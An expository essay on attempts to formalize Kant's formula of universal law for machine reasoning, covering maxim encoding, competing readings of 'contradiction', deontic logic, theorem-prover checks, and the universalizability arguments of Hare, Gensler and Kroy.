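# Computational Formalizations of Kant's Universalizability Test

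## Kant's test and what it takes to mechanize it

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that all moral duties rest on a single principle, which he called the categorical imperative because it binds anyone with a rational will, whatever that person wants. The first of his several versions, the formula of universal law, offers something close to a method. You suppose that everyone acted on the principle you are about to act on, and check whether that supposition is coherent. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have tried to make this method precise enough for a machine to carry out. Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization in 1976 but did not implement it on a computer. Thomas Powers assessed the prospects for a "Kantian machine" in 2006, and Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, ran a version of the test in a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks logical proofs.

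Kant's formula is attractive for machine ethics because it contains no list of forbidden actions. If it works as a procedure, a machine could use it to derive rules instead of storing them. Many systems in the field start from a list of rules (do not harm, do not lie) that people have to write beforehand. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that such rules apply to actions regardless of their purpose, and that a flat rule against harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient.

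### The formula and its four steps

The formula appears in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785; English translation at Project Gutenberg). In modern words, it is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. Kant also gives a more vivid version, which is to act as though your maxim were about to become a law of nature through your own will. For Kant, a *maxim* is the principle a person in fact acts on, while a law is a principle that every rational being ought to act on. "When short of money, borrow some and promise to repay it, knowing that you can't" is a maxim, and the test is meant to determine whether it could also be a law.

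"Will" is a stronger word than "want". Someone who wills an end is committed to it, and Kant thought that a rational person would also will the indispensable means within his power. This is one reason the test differs from the golden rule, which is based on how you would like others to treat you. Kant dismissed that rule in a footnote because it yields no duties to oneself, a person could escape the duty of benevolence by gladly giving up everyone else's help, and a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who sentences him.

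Following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Moral Philosophy* lays the formula out as a decision procedure:

1. State the maxim in the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E".
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances necessarily acts this way. The result is the *universalized world*.
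3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in that world.
4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

Acting on a maxim is permissible only if the maxim passes every step. A maxim that fails at step 3 involves a *contradiction in conception*, and the agent has a *perfect duty* not to act on it, which Kant says allows no exception for the sake of inclination. A maxim that passes step 3 but fails at step 4 involves a *contradiction in the will*. It yields an *imperfect duty*, which requires the agent to adopt some end but leaves open when and how much to do for it. The Stanford entry gives perfect duties the form "one must never (or always) do this in C" and imperfect duties the form "one must sometimes and to some extent do this in C". The duty to help is imperfect because the negation of "never help anyone" is only "sometimes help someone". Kant also thought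 that nobody can will a maxim as a law if nobody can conceive it as one, so a program that finds a failure at step 3 can stop there.

Kant illustrated the procedure with four cases: a perfect and an imperfect duty to oneself, and a perfect and an imperfect duty to others. In the first, a man in despair adopts the principle of ending his life out of self-love when he expects more evil than satisfaction from living longer. Kant replies that the function of self-love is to further life, so a nature in which the same feeling destroyed life by law would contradict itself. In the second, a man who needs money borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and both the promise and its purpose would become impossible.

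Two of Kant's examples illustrate imperfect duties. In the first, a man in comfortable circumstances prefers a life of pleasure to developing a useful talent. Kant grants that a world of idlers could exist, but holds that a rational being necessarily wills the development of his faculties, because they serve him for all sorts of purposes. In the second, a prosperous man resolves to take nothing from others and to give them no help. Humanity could survive under that law too, but the man could not will it, because it would deprive him of help he may one day need.

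### What Kant leaves to the reader

Most readers can follow these arguments without deciding exactly what a maxim is, but a program needs a data structure to represent one. Singh uses a triple (C, A, G), read "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Olson keeps only the act and the purpose, because including circumstances would let people tailor a maxim by adding details until it passes, and leaves circumstances out until someone finds a safe way to include them.

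The circumstances C in a maxim can be stated in two ways. Kant's borrower acts when he *thinks* himself in want of money, so his maxim depends on a belief. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* defends the other form as the standard one: "when you are in circumstances C", whatever you believe. The two forms generate different laws. Under Kant's wording, false promises are made by everyone who believes they are poor, even mistakenly, but not by people who are poor without realizing it. A logic that handles this wording must also represent what people believe, which the simpler form does not require.

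Then there is universalizing. Suppose that Karli, in Olson's running example, plans to make her friend Jan a false promise of repayment in order to get money for a trip. The corresponding law can hardly be that the whole world makes false promises to Jan. Some details have to go and others have to stay, and Olson's solution is to replace names with variables. Karli's maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

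The operation takes the agent, together with every name in the purpose, and generalizes over them with "for all" (∀). Names that occur only in the act get "there is" (∃). The output is

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))).

In English, the law is that everyone who wills to have money for travel makes a false promise to somebody. A machine can perform this operation without judgment, which is a merit, but the programmer still needs judgment to choose the encoding. "Travel" stays in the law because it is part of a predicate's name. If the programmer had written the purpose as HasMoneyFor(karli, travel), "travel" would count as a name like "karli", the operation would replace it too, and the law would cover everyone who wants money for anything. The operation provides no basis for choosing between the two encodings.

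Contradiction needs a definition too. The Stanford entry points out that a maxim of making lying promises whenever they get you what you want is not self-contradictory, so a program that examined only the maxim would accept it. Korsgaard, whose *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985) influenced both Singh and Olson, similarly argues that a contradiction in the universalized maxim does not prove there is one in the maxim itself. On her account, the test shows whether the reasons contained in a maxim are sufficient for acting on it. The conflict arises when the agent tries to act on the maxim in a world where it is also the law. Commentators disagree about whether the act must become impossible in that world or merely useless for its purpose.

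Once somebody has settled that, searching for a conflict is fairly standard computing. The textbook chapter *Proving by Contradiction* describes programs that treat certain statements as assumptions and show that some combination of them is incompatible. But this does not show which statement in the combination to reject. If the maxim, its law and six facts about lending money cannot all be true together, one of the facts may be wrong rather than the maxim.

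The program needs background facts. Kant remarks that if all borrowers lied, everyone would ridicule promises to repay, and readers accept this because they know how trust works. Singh has to state it as an explicit assumption that if everyone utters a given statement as a falsehood, nobody believes that statement. Both Singh and Olson insist that the background knowledge in their systems is non-moral, and Singh adds that it is sparse and uncontroversial. The cases of neglected talents and refused help need further premises about what every rational agent wills and needs.

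Kant wanted the foundations of ethics not to depend on experience, but according to the Stanford entry, many of the specific duties he derived appear to rest on general facts about human beings, though on another interpretation he was working with a priori models of human life rather than observations. The dispute changes little for a programmer, who has to write these premises into the file either way. Singh's system also has no component for turning a real situation into a maxim, so a person does it by hand.

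### The logic, and what a prover guarantees

Ordinary logic deals with what is the case. Kant's test also involves what could be and what ought to be the case, which logicians express with modal operators. These are defined using possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, with links from every world to its neighbours. The formula □p ("necessarily p") is true at a world when p is true at all of its neighbours, and ◇p ("possibly p") is true when p is true in at least one of them. The third step of Kant's procedure is roughly to check whether ◇p is true when p is "the law holds and the agent still acts on the maxim".

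Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, replaces □ with an operator O. Op is usually taken to be true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every neighbouring world where people do all that they ought to do. "p is forbidden" becomes O¬p, and "p is permissible" becomes ¬O¬p. Since people break their duties, p does not follow from Op.

The plain operator handles conditional duties badly. Let B stand for "you break your promise", and suppose you ought not to, so O¬B holds. B is then false in every ideal world, so "if B, then A" is true in every ideal world for any A, and O(B → A) follows. This implies that if you break your promise you ought to apologize, but also that you ought to gloat about it. Dyadic deontic logic was designed for such cases. Its two-place operator O{A|B}, read "A is obligatory given B", evaluates the duty within the context B. Singh uses José Carmo and Andrew Jones's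 version.

None of this machinery includes Kant's formula. Singh confirmed this with Nitpick, a tool that searches for countermodels, and then added the formula as an axiom.

A *countermodel* is a structure in which the axioms are true and a claimed theorem is false. A proof derives the claim from the axioms by fixed rules, so the claim holds in every structure where the axioms hold. For example, two axioms might be that everyone who is short of money makes false promises to repay, and that when everyone who is short of money does this, nobody believes such promises. It doesn't follow that Karli, who is short of money, gets none. In a world containing only Karli and Jan, Jan could disbelieve her promise but give her the money out of pity. Both axioms are true in that world and Karli has her money, so it is a countermodel to the claim that she gets none.

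The countermodel exposes a missing premise, namely that lenders pay only when they believe the promise. It does not establish that false promises are permissible, because failing to prove a prohibition is different from proving a permission. The two are easy to confuse when reading a prover's output.

In an interactive theorem prover such as Isabelle/HOL, which Singh used, a person writes the definitions, the axioms and the claim. Automatic tools search for a proof or a countermodel, and a small core program checks every step of any proof they find. A checked proof guarantees only that the claim follows from what is in the file. Isabelle can also list the facts that a proof used, so a reader can trace a verdict back to its premises. The prover cannot check whether those premises are true, or whether the file's definition of a lie matches what people mean by lying.

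The worst case is a file whose axioms contradict each other. Given p, the statement "p or q" is true for any q you like; given not-p as well, q has to be true. As the online logic text *Contradictory Premises* explains, one such clash is enough to prove any conclusion at all. A program in that state will prove that lying is forbidden and, a moment later, that it is permissible. These are *vacuous proofs*, formally valid and worth nothing. (A proof can also be vacuous because it concerns a condition that never obtains.)

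Inconsistent background knowledge is a particular problem for Kantian systems because they test maxims by looking for contradictions. If a program condemns a maxim whenever its universalization leads to a contradiction, inconsistent background knowledge will make it condemn every maxim, including innocent ones. The standard precaution is to use a model finder to find a structure in which all the axioms are true. Singh ran this check with Nitpick after adding Kant's formula, and it found such a structure.

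A valid proof from consistent axioms can still give the wrong moral verdict. In the literature on Kant, a *false positive* is a wrong maxim that passes the test, and a *false negative* is an innocent maxim that fails it. Richard McCarty's paper *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (*Mind*, 2015) gives an example of a false negative: "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". Doing this isn't wrong, but if everyone did it, the banks could not pay.

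These labels treat passing as the positive result, whereas in medicine a positive result means that the test has found the disease. *Type I and type II errors* gives the parallel case of a fire alarm that goes off when there is no fire. Anyone who thinks of Kant's formula as an alarm for wrongdoing will therefore expect the labels to be reversed and will call the savings maxim a false positive.

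## Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant wrote that a maxim like the borrower's would destroy itself as a universal law, but he did not say exactly what kind of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard sorted the commentators' answers into logical, teleological and practical readings. The three readings give the same result for false promises but different results for killing, so a programmer's choice of which one to encode settles some moral cases in advance.

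Let a maxim have circumstances C, act A and purpose G, and let U be the law that everyone in C does A to achieve G.

- On the logical reading, the maxim fails if nobody could do A in a world where U holds.
- On the teleological reading, it fails if U could not be a law in a nature organized around purposes. In the simplest version, acts and instincts have natural purposes, and the maxim fails if U would leave one of them less than the best means to its own purpose.
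- On the practical reading, it fails if someone who did A in a world where U holds could not achieve G by doing it.

G is the agent's own purpose, so on the practical reading every maxim has to state a purpose. A natural purpose may be something the agent doesn't care about.

### The false promise

On the logical reading, Karli's false promise to Jan fails the test because her act would be impossible if her maxim were a universal law. One argument is that a promise needs somebody to accept it, and nobody would accept these promises. Korsgaard thinks it is clearer to say that the practice of promising repayment would have died out after so many violations. The law then describes everyone in need making a kind of promise that no longer exists.

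The dying-out version takes time, which is hard to represent in a program that compares possible worlds without any history. In *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Kleingeld (2017) argues that the collapse is immediate. Kant assumes that people know the law, and if Karli and Jan both know that Karli won't repay, she cannot make Jan a real promise. In *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature*, Kahn (2019) points out that a defender of the practical reading can use the same assumption. With this assumption, a programmer needs an axiom about what people know but doesn't need to model how trust declines.

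The teleological argument depends on the natural purpose of promising in general, not on Karli's wish for money. Suppose that purpose is to create the trust that makes cooperation possible. Karli's maxim then fails because promising would serve that purpose badly if everyone in need lied.

On the practical reading, the contradiction depends on whether Karli gets the money. She says the words, but Jan doesn't believe them, so she gets nothing. It doesn't matter whether her words still count as a promise.

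All three readings condemn the maxim of making a false promise. As Kahn notes, a maxim that fails on the logical reading also fails on the practical one, because nobody can achieve a purpose by an act that nobody can perform. The converse does not hold, since an act can remain possible but no longer achieve its purpose.

Kant's text doesn't settle the choice between readings. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, finds the logical reading more faithful to the text. Kahn thinks the practical reading better explains why Kant called both the promise and its purpose impossible. On that reading the purpose fails because the promise does, whereas on the logical reading Kant had no need to mention the purpose. Korsgaard suspects Kant never noticed the difference, and she argues on philosophical rather than textual grounds. Kahn objects that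 if the texts are ambiguous, perhaps we should stay agnostic about what Kant meant. That is a fair point about Kant, but someone building a test can adopt a reading because it works.

### Korsgaard's argument for the practical reading

Korsgaard's main argument starts from Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which have the form "if you want G, do A". Kant held that these are analytic, meaning they are true simply because of what it is to will an end. Applied to Karli, the argument runs as follows.

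1. To will a purpose, rather than just wish for it, is to regard yourself as the cause that will bring it about.
2. A cause works through causal connections, and the connections available to you are your means. Willing the purpose therefore includes willing the means, as something that will produce it.
3. Karli's maxim depends on such a connection: a false promise will get her the money.
4. The connection exists only because most people who promise to repay are honest. If everyone in her position lied, it would be gone.
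5. When Karli wills her maxim as a law, she wills the world in which it is gone.
6. She therefore wills to get money by a false promise and also wills that false promises get nobody money. She thwarts the purpose she is pursuing.

Step 4 brings in facts about lenders. The philosophical argument depends on steps 1 and 2, which Korsgaard takes to show that Kant had a specifically practical sense of "contradiction", as strong as the theoretical one. In a later paper, *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, Kleingeld (2023) grants that thwarting your own purpose is irrational but argues that Kant introduces no new sense of "contradiction" when he discusses the formula. The dispute matters to someone using a theorem prover because a prover detects only contradictions of the form p and not-p. Whoever encodes the practical reading therefore has to add a premise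 that turns a thwarted purpose into a contradiction of that form, or directly into a prohibition.

Korsgaard also wants a notion of rationality that does not assume morality. John Stuart Mill complained that Kant finds no contradictions, only consequences that nobody would choose. Replying that a rational being by definition opposes bad consequences would assume the moral conclusion. The practical reading assumes only that people who will an end also will the means. It also covers both parts of Kant's test with one sense of contradiction. A contradiction in conception thwarts the purpose stated in the maxim, while a contradiction in the will thwarts a purpose that belongs to any rational will.

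Hegel objected that there is nothing contradictory about a world without promises or deposits, so Kant must be assuming that such things ought to exist. The practical reading answers this well, because Karli is about to use a promise and so needs promises to work. That answer isn't available on the teleological reading. H. J. Paton, its main defender, held that a rational will aims at a systematic harmony of human purposes, and he conceded that the argument about promises must also assume that keeping them is essential to that harmony. Someone who doesn't share this assumption can accept a world without promises without contradiction.

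F. H. Bradley made the opposite objection, that the test seems to condemn charity, because if everyone helped the poor there would be no poor left to help. Korsgaard answers that the purpose of helping is relief, which a world without poverty provides in a better way. Her verdict is surely right, but a program that applies the practical definition literally would still condemn charity, because in that world nobody relieves anyone's poverty by giving. If the program instead checks whether G comes about in any way at all, charity passes, but so does Karli's promise in the world where Jan pays her out of pity.

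A better method is to consider only situations in which the maxim's circumstances hold. In those situations, a gift relieves someone who is poor, while a false promise fails to get money for someone who needs it. But if the law leaves nobody poor, the statement "for everyone who meets a poor person, giving fails" is vacuously true, and a program that doesn't check for this case would wrongly classify charity as impermissible.

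### Killing for a night's sleep

Paul Dietrichson, a defender of the logical reading, imagined a mother whose rule is to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. He saw that a world in which every mother followed this rule is conceivable. Korsgaard objects that the rule is not yet a maxim, since a baby's weight is not recognizable as a reason for killing it. She rewrites it as killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. The new version still produces no logical contradiction, since such killings could happen in our own world.

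She explains this by distinguishing conventional acts from natural ones. Promising is a conventional act because it exists only while people generally follow the rules of a practice, so universal violation would end the practice. Killing is a natural act that depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however often people do it.

Dietrichson's answer was that the maxim can be conceived as a law but not willed as one. Korsgaard replies that this would wrongly make the duty not to kill a child an imperfect one. In Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*, some duties about ends are perfect, but these, unlike the duty not to murder, are not enforceable, since the law cannot make a person hold an end.

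*Murder and Mayhem* (Herman 1989) starts from the surprising fact that Kant says almost nothing about violent wrongs other than suicide. According to Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Herman's paper diagnosed what she calls the Latitude Problem. Killing for convenience produces only a contradiction in the will. If such contradictions generate only duties with latitude, an agent must refrain from convenience killing only sometimes and to some extent, which is absurd. Kleingeld argues that a contradiction in the will still makes these killings impermissible in every case. The wording of the formula supports her, because it forbids acting on any maxim that you cannot will as a law, whichever way the maxim fails. A program that labels every failure in the will "imperfect duty, latitude allowed" would therefore be dangerous.

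The teleological reading could give parental feeling the natural purpose of protecting children, but it would then face Korsgaard's objection to Kant's suicide argument. The man who wants to die does not need the instinct of self-preservation and can will that nature do without both the instinct and its purpose. A parent who wants only to sleep can likewise will that nature do without parental feeling and its purpose.

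Korsgaard never returns to the crying child after rewriting the case, but the maxim passes the test under the practical reading. If all parents of such children killed them in order to sleep, the parents would sleep, so the killing would still achieve its purpose.

Korsgaard does try to show that the practical reading can condemn other killings. Suppose you are second in line for a job and consider murdering the candidate ahead of you. If your purpose is to have him dead, murder works however many people do it. But if you want to secure the job, then if everyone did the same, you would be the next victim, and you cannot hold a job when you are dead. Korsgaard generalizes this with Mill's point that to want something is to want to be secure in having it, and universal violence removes that security. She also argues that employers would abandon a selection process that murder regularly corrupted,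 much as colleges would drop an entrance examination on which everyone cheated. *About the Groundwork*, an online commentary, objects that the job example turns a natural act into a conventional one. This objection succeeds against the argument about selection, which depends on an institution, but is weaker against the argument about staying alive.

Neither argument produces a contradiction in the case of the crying child. The law permits killing only noisy children, so it threatens no adult's life or sleep, and the killing brings quiet whether or not any institution exists. To get a contradiction, one would have to widen the maxim to "kill whoever disturbs my sleep". An adult could then be a victim, but this is not the maxim the parent holds.

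Such redescriptions can change the test's result. In *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime*, Korsgaard discusses killing harmful people to make everyone happier. As a universal law, this would make everyone less happy, because they would fear being judged harmful. Kleingeld offers a maxim of killing a few people to save a greater number, which differs mainly in its purpose. Universal practice would achieve that purpose by saving more lives, so the practical reading permits the killing.

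Korsgaard admits that killing for revenge or out of hatred is hard to condemn on her reading, because the killer wants an immediate result, not lasting security. Adding that the killer wants to get away with it doesn't help, because that is a separate purpose, and a killer willing to accept the consequences would still pass the test. Suicide to escape misery also passes. She thinks Kant built his account around people who make exceptions of themselves, and it handles cheating better than killing out of hatred.

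### Conflicts between intentions

Onora O'Neill locates the inconsistency in what an agent intends. For her, a maxim is the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific intentions. One maxim can lie behind many different acts, so a record of someone's acts would not by itself reveal it. In *Consistency in action*, O'Neill (1989) contrasts Kant's test with the golden rule, rule utilitarianism and other tests whose results depend on what people happen to want. Her version of Kant's test relies on norms of rational intending, such as the norm that whoever intends an end must intend the necessary means and some sufficient ones.

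On O'Neill's view, as Kleingeld reports it, an agent must be able to adopt a maxim and at the same time will that others adopt it. A maxim can fail this test in two ways. The agent's project may be impossible in the universalized world, as deceiving people by false promises is in a world of universal deception. Or the universalized maxim may conflict with what agents who know their own vulnerability must will. Violence that remains effective when universalized does not fail in the first way, so on this account too, the crying child case seems to require more than a contradiction in conception.

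Kleingeld's own proposal is based on the word "simultaneously" in Kant's formula. She locates the contradiction between willing a maxim as your own principle and willing it as a universal law, whereas most interpreters look for it inside the universalized world. Her simple example is willing that you eat chocolate while willing that nobody does. Similarly, Karli wills that she get money by a false promise while willing a law under which nobody, including her, can get money that way.

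That last step relies on Kleingeld's principle that if you know that x necessarily and immediately implies y, then in willing x you will y. With W for "Karli wills" and p for "Karli gets money by a false promise", the result is Wp and W¬p. This is attractive for a formalizer because, given a rule against willing both p and not-p, the clash is an ordinary logical contradiction. In a reply to Jens Timmermann, Kleingeld adds that the contradiction arises hypothetically, in moral reflection, and is not already present in the will of an immoral agent. So a program should suppose both volitions, derive the clash and then discard them, rather than record them as facts about a liar.

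Kahn doubts that this reading is new, because under the logical and practical readings we already test whether an agent could act on the maxim in a world where it is law. And if a maxim cannot be a law, you cannot will it as one, so the word "simultaneously" adds nothing. Kleingeld replies that a maxim that cannot be a law fails the whole formula, just as a candidate who can't start the engine fails the driving test, not a separate engine-starting test. That is a reasonable account of what the failure is, but the verdict on the false promise stays the same, and reaching it still requires all the facts about lenders.

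The proposal makes more difference in cases of violence, but only with an addition Kleingeld made in 2023. She now also counts it as a contradiction when willing the law conflicts with willing what every finite rational being necessarily wills, namely the means to its present and possible future ends. Under a law of killing out of hatred, others would kill you whenever they hated you, and you could then pursue no ends at all, so you cannot will both the law and those means. She extends the argument to killing people who disturb one's sleep, which is the widened maxim again. A law about killing crying children would not apply to an adult, unless one counts it as having applied to her in infancy. The case that started the dispute therefore still depends on how broadly one writes the maxim.

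### What a formal language has to express

The logical reading needs the least input. A maxim fails when ¬◇(U ∧ Does(i, A)) holds, where ◇ means "possibly" and i is the agent. The purpose appears only in the description of the law. A programmer still has to supply facts about what counts as a given act, for instance that nothing counts as a promise if nobody could accept it. Without these facts, ◇ will range over worlds in which people keep making false promises forever, and Karli's maxim will pass.

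The teleological reading also needs a language with a function that assigns natural purposes to acts and instincts, and a way to compare how well different things serve a purpose. Someone has to fill in the assignments. Paton's version requires a premise about which purposes belong to a harmonious system, and adding that premise is close to writing the moral answers in by hand.

The practical reading, which Singh encoded, requires representing the agent's purpose G and what it means for an act A to bring G about. Roughly, a maxim fails when its circumstances can still arise under the law, but the agent cannot be in them, do A and bring about G by doing A. The words "by doing A" are hard to formalize. In ordinary logic, "if A then G" is true whenever G is true, so Karli's promise would count as successful even if Jan paid her out of pity. "Necessarily, if A then G" is stronger, but any act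 would still count as a means to something that was bound to happen anyway.

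## Universality as judging like cases alike

The logical, teleological and practical readings all start from the universalized world, in which everyone acts on the maxim at once. Several formal systems instead treat universality as a requirement to judge like cases alike, without modelling that world. If it is permissible for Karli to make Jan a false promise, it is permissible for anyone in a similar case to make one, including to Karli.

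Forschler (2017), in *Universal practice and universal applicability tests in moral philosophy*, separates the two ideas under the names in his title and complains that philosophers keep confusing them. Let Mx mean "x acts on maxim M", and let C be whatever condition acting on the maxim has to meet, for instance that it does not frustrate the agent's own ends. Then

- universal applicability is □∀x C(Mx);
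- universal practice is □C(∀x Mx).

Applicability and practice differ only in the order of the symbols. Under applicability, C has to hold for each individual who might act on M, in every possible situation and whatever other people are doing. Under practice, C has to hold only on the assumption that everyone acts on M, so it doesn't matter what would happen if half the population did.

### Driving on the left

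The maxim of always driving on the left in order to arrive safely passes a test of universal practice, because if everyone follows it, nobody meets oncoming traffic and everyone arrives. It fails a test of universal applicability, because the possible situations include driving in Germany, where traffic keeps to the right. Forschler (2012), in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, borrows this example from Russell Hardin and adds two more. Absolute pacifism is harmless where everyone is a pacifist, but it can leave a lone pacifist unable to defend anyone. Another maxim is to give exactly an equal share of the help that people need, based on the number of people able to give it. If ten people could each give a tenth of $1,000, universal practice raises the full sum, but if only two of them follow the maxim, they give only $200 in total.

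Forschler thinks Kant confused the two ideas. Kant wanted applicability, a law that holds for a rational will in any situation. But his formula tests whether you could will your maxim if your willing it made everybody else adopt it too. Those circumstances are rather unusual and differ from yours, so the result does not settle what you may do now. With W for "I will that", Forschler writes Kant's formula as W∀xMx. He thinks Kant should have kept the requirement ∀xWMx instead.

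When Forschler put these cases to Kantians, they told him that these were not proper maxims, or that nobody sane would act on them. He answers that common sense is then stricter than Kant's formula. This is a good reply, but a programmer needn't give up universal practice because of it. A program could apply Korsgaard's practical test to the actual world as well as to the universalized one, which would stop the driver in Germany. However, keeping left would still pass as a lifelong policy for someone in England who might one day cross the Channel.

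Forschler also holds that a maxim which fails under universal practice must fail under universal applicability, because the worlds where everyone follows it are among the possible ones. This depends on what counts as part of a case. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who brought the term "supervenience" into ethics, held that a moral fact about a person always follows from a general premise, "for all x, if Gx then Fx", and a particular one, Ga, where F is a moral property and G describes the situation without naming anyone. G may include what other people do. If Karli's situation includes the fact that most borrowers keep their promises, she need not consider a world where all of them lie, because it is not a like case. A system that defines like cases this way cannot reject her maxim on the ground that trust would collapse if everyone followed it.

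Karli might also write a condition into her maxim, so that she makes a false promise when most other people keep theirs. A driver's maxim of keeping to whichever side is customary also depends on what others do, but it seems innocent. Forschler distinguishes the two by probability. Karli's chance of achieving her rational ends would rise if everyone were disposed to follow the driving maxim and fall if everyone were disposed to free-ride. He argues that Kantians need probabilities anyway, since it is *possible* for a lying promise to succeed among universal liars (cosmic rays might strike the lender's brain). A programmer who follows him has to replace ◇ with probabilities and needs a list of Karli's rational ends.

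### Hare's debtor and the fanatic

Hare's universal prescriptivism makes two claims about the moral use of the word "ought". An "ought" judgement is *universalizable*, so whoever makes it about one case must make it about every case with the same universal properties, no matter who occupies which role. It is also *prescriptive*, so whoever sincerely accepts "I ought to do A" thereby accepts the command "let me do A", and acts on it if able. Hare presented both claims as facts about the word's meaning and thought that together they were enough to generate moral arguments.

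Hare's main example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), involves three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison debtors who do not pay. B wants to have A imprisoned and wonders whether he can say that he ought to.

1. B tries out the judgement "I ought to put A in prison, because he won't pay me."
2. By universalizability, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison the debtor.
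3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept "C ought to put me in prison."
4. By prescriptivity, he must accept "let C put me in prison."
5. B does not accept this, so he has to give up the judgement he started with.

Hare compared the procedure to testing a scientific hypothesis. B proposes a principle, derives a consequence and rejects the principle because he cannot accept the consequence. B must make the same judgment about an imagined case in which he is the debtor, so C does not have to exist, and a real C only makes the case harder to ignore.

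B considers one creditor and one debtor at a time, so it doesn't matter whether prisons would overflow or lending would stop if all creditors imprisoned their debtors. B's rejection in step 5 also depends on his not wanting to go to prison. If he didn't mind, the argument would stop at step 4. Kant's test is supposed to work without relying on facts about what someone wants.

Hare acknowledged that B can avoid the contradiction by refusing to make any moral judgement and having A locked up anyway. B can then no longer claim that he ought to do it or that A deserves it.

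A more troubling opponent makes the judgement and accepts everything that follows from it. Hare's example is a Nazi who thinks that Jews ought to be killed and who, when told that he is of Jewish descent, says that he and his family should be killed too. Hare called such a person a fanatic, meaning someone so attached to an ideal that he would sacrifice everyone's interests to it, including his own. The fanatic is consistent, so the test does not rule out his principle, even though it is abhorrent.

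In 1963 Hare conceded that logic could not refute the fanatic, but he argued that real fanatics are very rare. He thought that most people who sound like fanatics have not imagined the victim's position or have their facts wrong, and that the argument can change their minds. He is probably right, but his reply replaces a result about the test with a prediction about psychology.

Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives a stronger reply. He argued that to know fully what it is like to be in someone's position, you must represent that person's preferences to yourself, and that you then acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen to you if you were in that position. The fanatic therefore has to weigh his ideal against the victims' wish to live as if both were his own. If his ideal has strength 10 and each of three victims has a wish of strength 8, their wishes total 24,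 and he must give up the killing. Hare accepted that a sufficiently intense ideal could outweigh the victims' wishes, but thought that no actual person has one.

This reply makes Hare a utilitarian, since whoever judges universally must now maximize total preference satisfaction across everyone affected. It also rests on the disputed claim that understanding a preference means acquiring one. You can understand exactly how much somebody wants to win a race without wanting, even hypothetically, for them to win. Without that claim, the fanatic is consistent again.

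### Gensler's golden-rule theorem

The logician Harry Gensler turned this style of argument into a formal system in *Formal Ethics* (1996). He works with "all right" rather than "ought". His main result is a version of the golden rule derived from axioms, and a simplified derivation needs three of them. Let *a* be Karli's false promise to Jan. Let *a\** be the imagined act with the roles reversed, in which Jan makes the false promise to Karli and Karli has all of Jan's properties, including needs and tastes. R(*a*) means that *a* is all right.

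- **Universalizability.** If an act is all right, so is any actual or imagined act with the same universal properties, meaning those that one can describe without proper names. Swapping Karli and Jan changes only the names, so R(*a*) implies R(*a\**).
- **Prescriptivity.** To judge that an act is all right commits you to consenting to it.
- **Consistency of will and belief.** You ought not to combine beliefs, acts and attitudes that clash with one another, given the other axioms.

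The theorem then takes five steps.

1. Suppose that Karli is consistent and does *a*.
2. She then believes R(*a*), because her acts agree with her moral beliefs.
3. By universalizability, R(*a\**) follows from R(*a*). Being consistent, she believes R(*a\**) as well.
4. By prescriptivity, she consents to *a\**.
5. So if Karli is consistent and does *a*, she consents to *a\**. Doing *a* without consenting to *a\** is therefore inconsistent, and by the consistency axiom she ought not to combine the two.

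Step 2 needs a strong notion of consistency, on which a consistent person does something only if she thinks it is all right. Otherwise Karli could have no moral opinion about her promise, in which case she would not be acting against her beliefs but would not believe R(*a*) either. This notion assumes that the agent makes moral judgments, so it rules out the option Hare left open to B of making no moral judgment.

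In the notation of deontic logic, with p for "Karli does *a*" and q for "Karli does not consent to *a\**", the conclusion is O¬(p ∧ q). The obligation applies to the combination, so even if q is true and Karli would hate to be cheated in this way, it does not follow that she ought not to do *a*. A countermodel needs only one ideal world, in which Karli makes the false promise and consents to the reversed one. Since p is true and q is false there, O¬(p ∧ q) is true but O¬p is false. Karli can restore consistency by leaving Jan's money alone or by changing her attitude to being cheated, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

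Gensler had reasons for this apparent weakness. Under a rule of the form "don't do to others what you don't consent to for yourself", Kant's criminal could argue against the judge who sentences him. Under Gensler's version, the judge can sentence the criminal and consent to receiving a similar sentence for a similar crime. Reversing the roles also handles the case of a patient who wants a surgeon to remove his appendix. Under a literal golden rule, the patient should remove the surgeon's appendix. Under Gensler's version, he must imagine being a healthy surgeon whom an untrained patient is about to cut open, and he is unlikely to consent to that.

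However, the theorem condemns no act on its own. Gensler gives the example of a mine owner who pays workers a dollar a day and is willing to be paid the same in their place, because he falsely believes that one can live on it. The owner is consistent, so Gensler concluded that consistency has to be combined with knowledge of the facts and an ability to imagine the other person's position. Neither helps against Hare's fanatic, who may know all the facts.

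Gensler also derived a broader principle, which he named after Kant's formula: act only as you are willing for anyone to act in the same situation, whatever time or person you imagine yourself as. It covers third parties and your own future self, whom you may be harming now. It is still a principle of applicability, since "anyone" refers to each person individually. "Willing" refers to what the agent actually consents to. Olson warns against this reading of Kant, since Kant's test does not depend on what the agent would want others to do.

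### Kroy's formula

Moshe Kroy's *A Partial Formalization of Kant's Categorical Imperative* (1976) used the possible-worlds semantics that the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka had given for deontic logic. With P for "it is permissible that", which is true if the thing happens in at least one ideal world, the core of Kroy's version of the formula of universal law is

P A(k) → ∀x P A(x).

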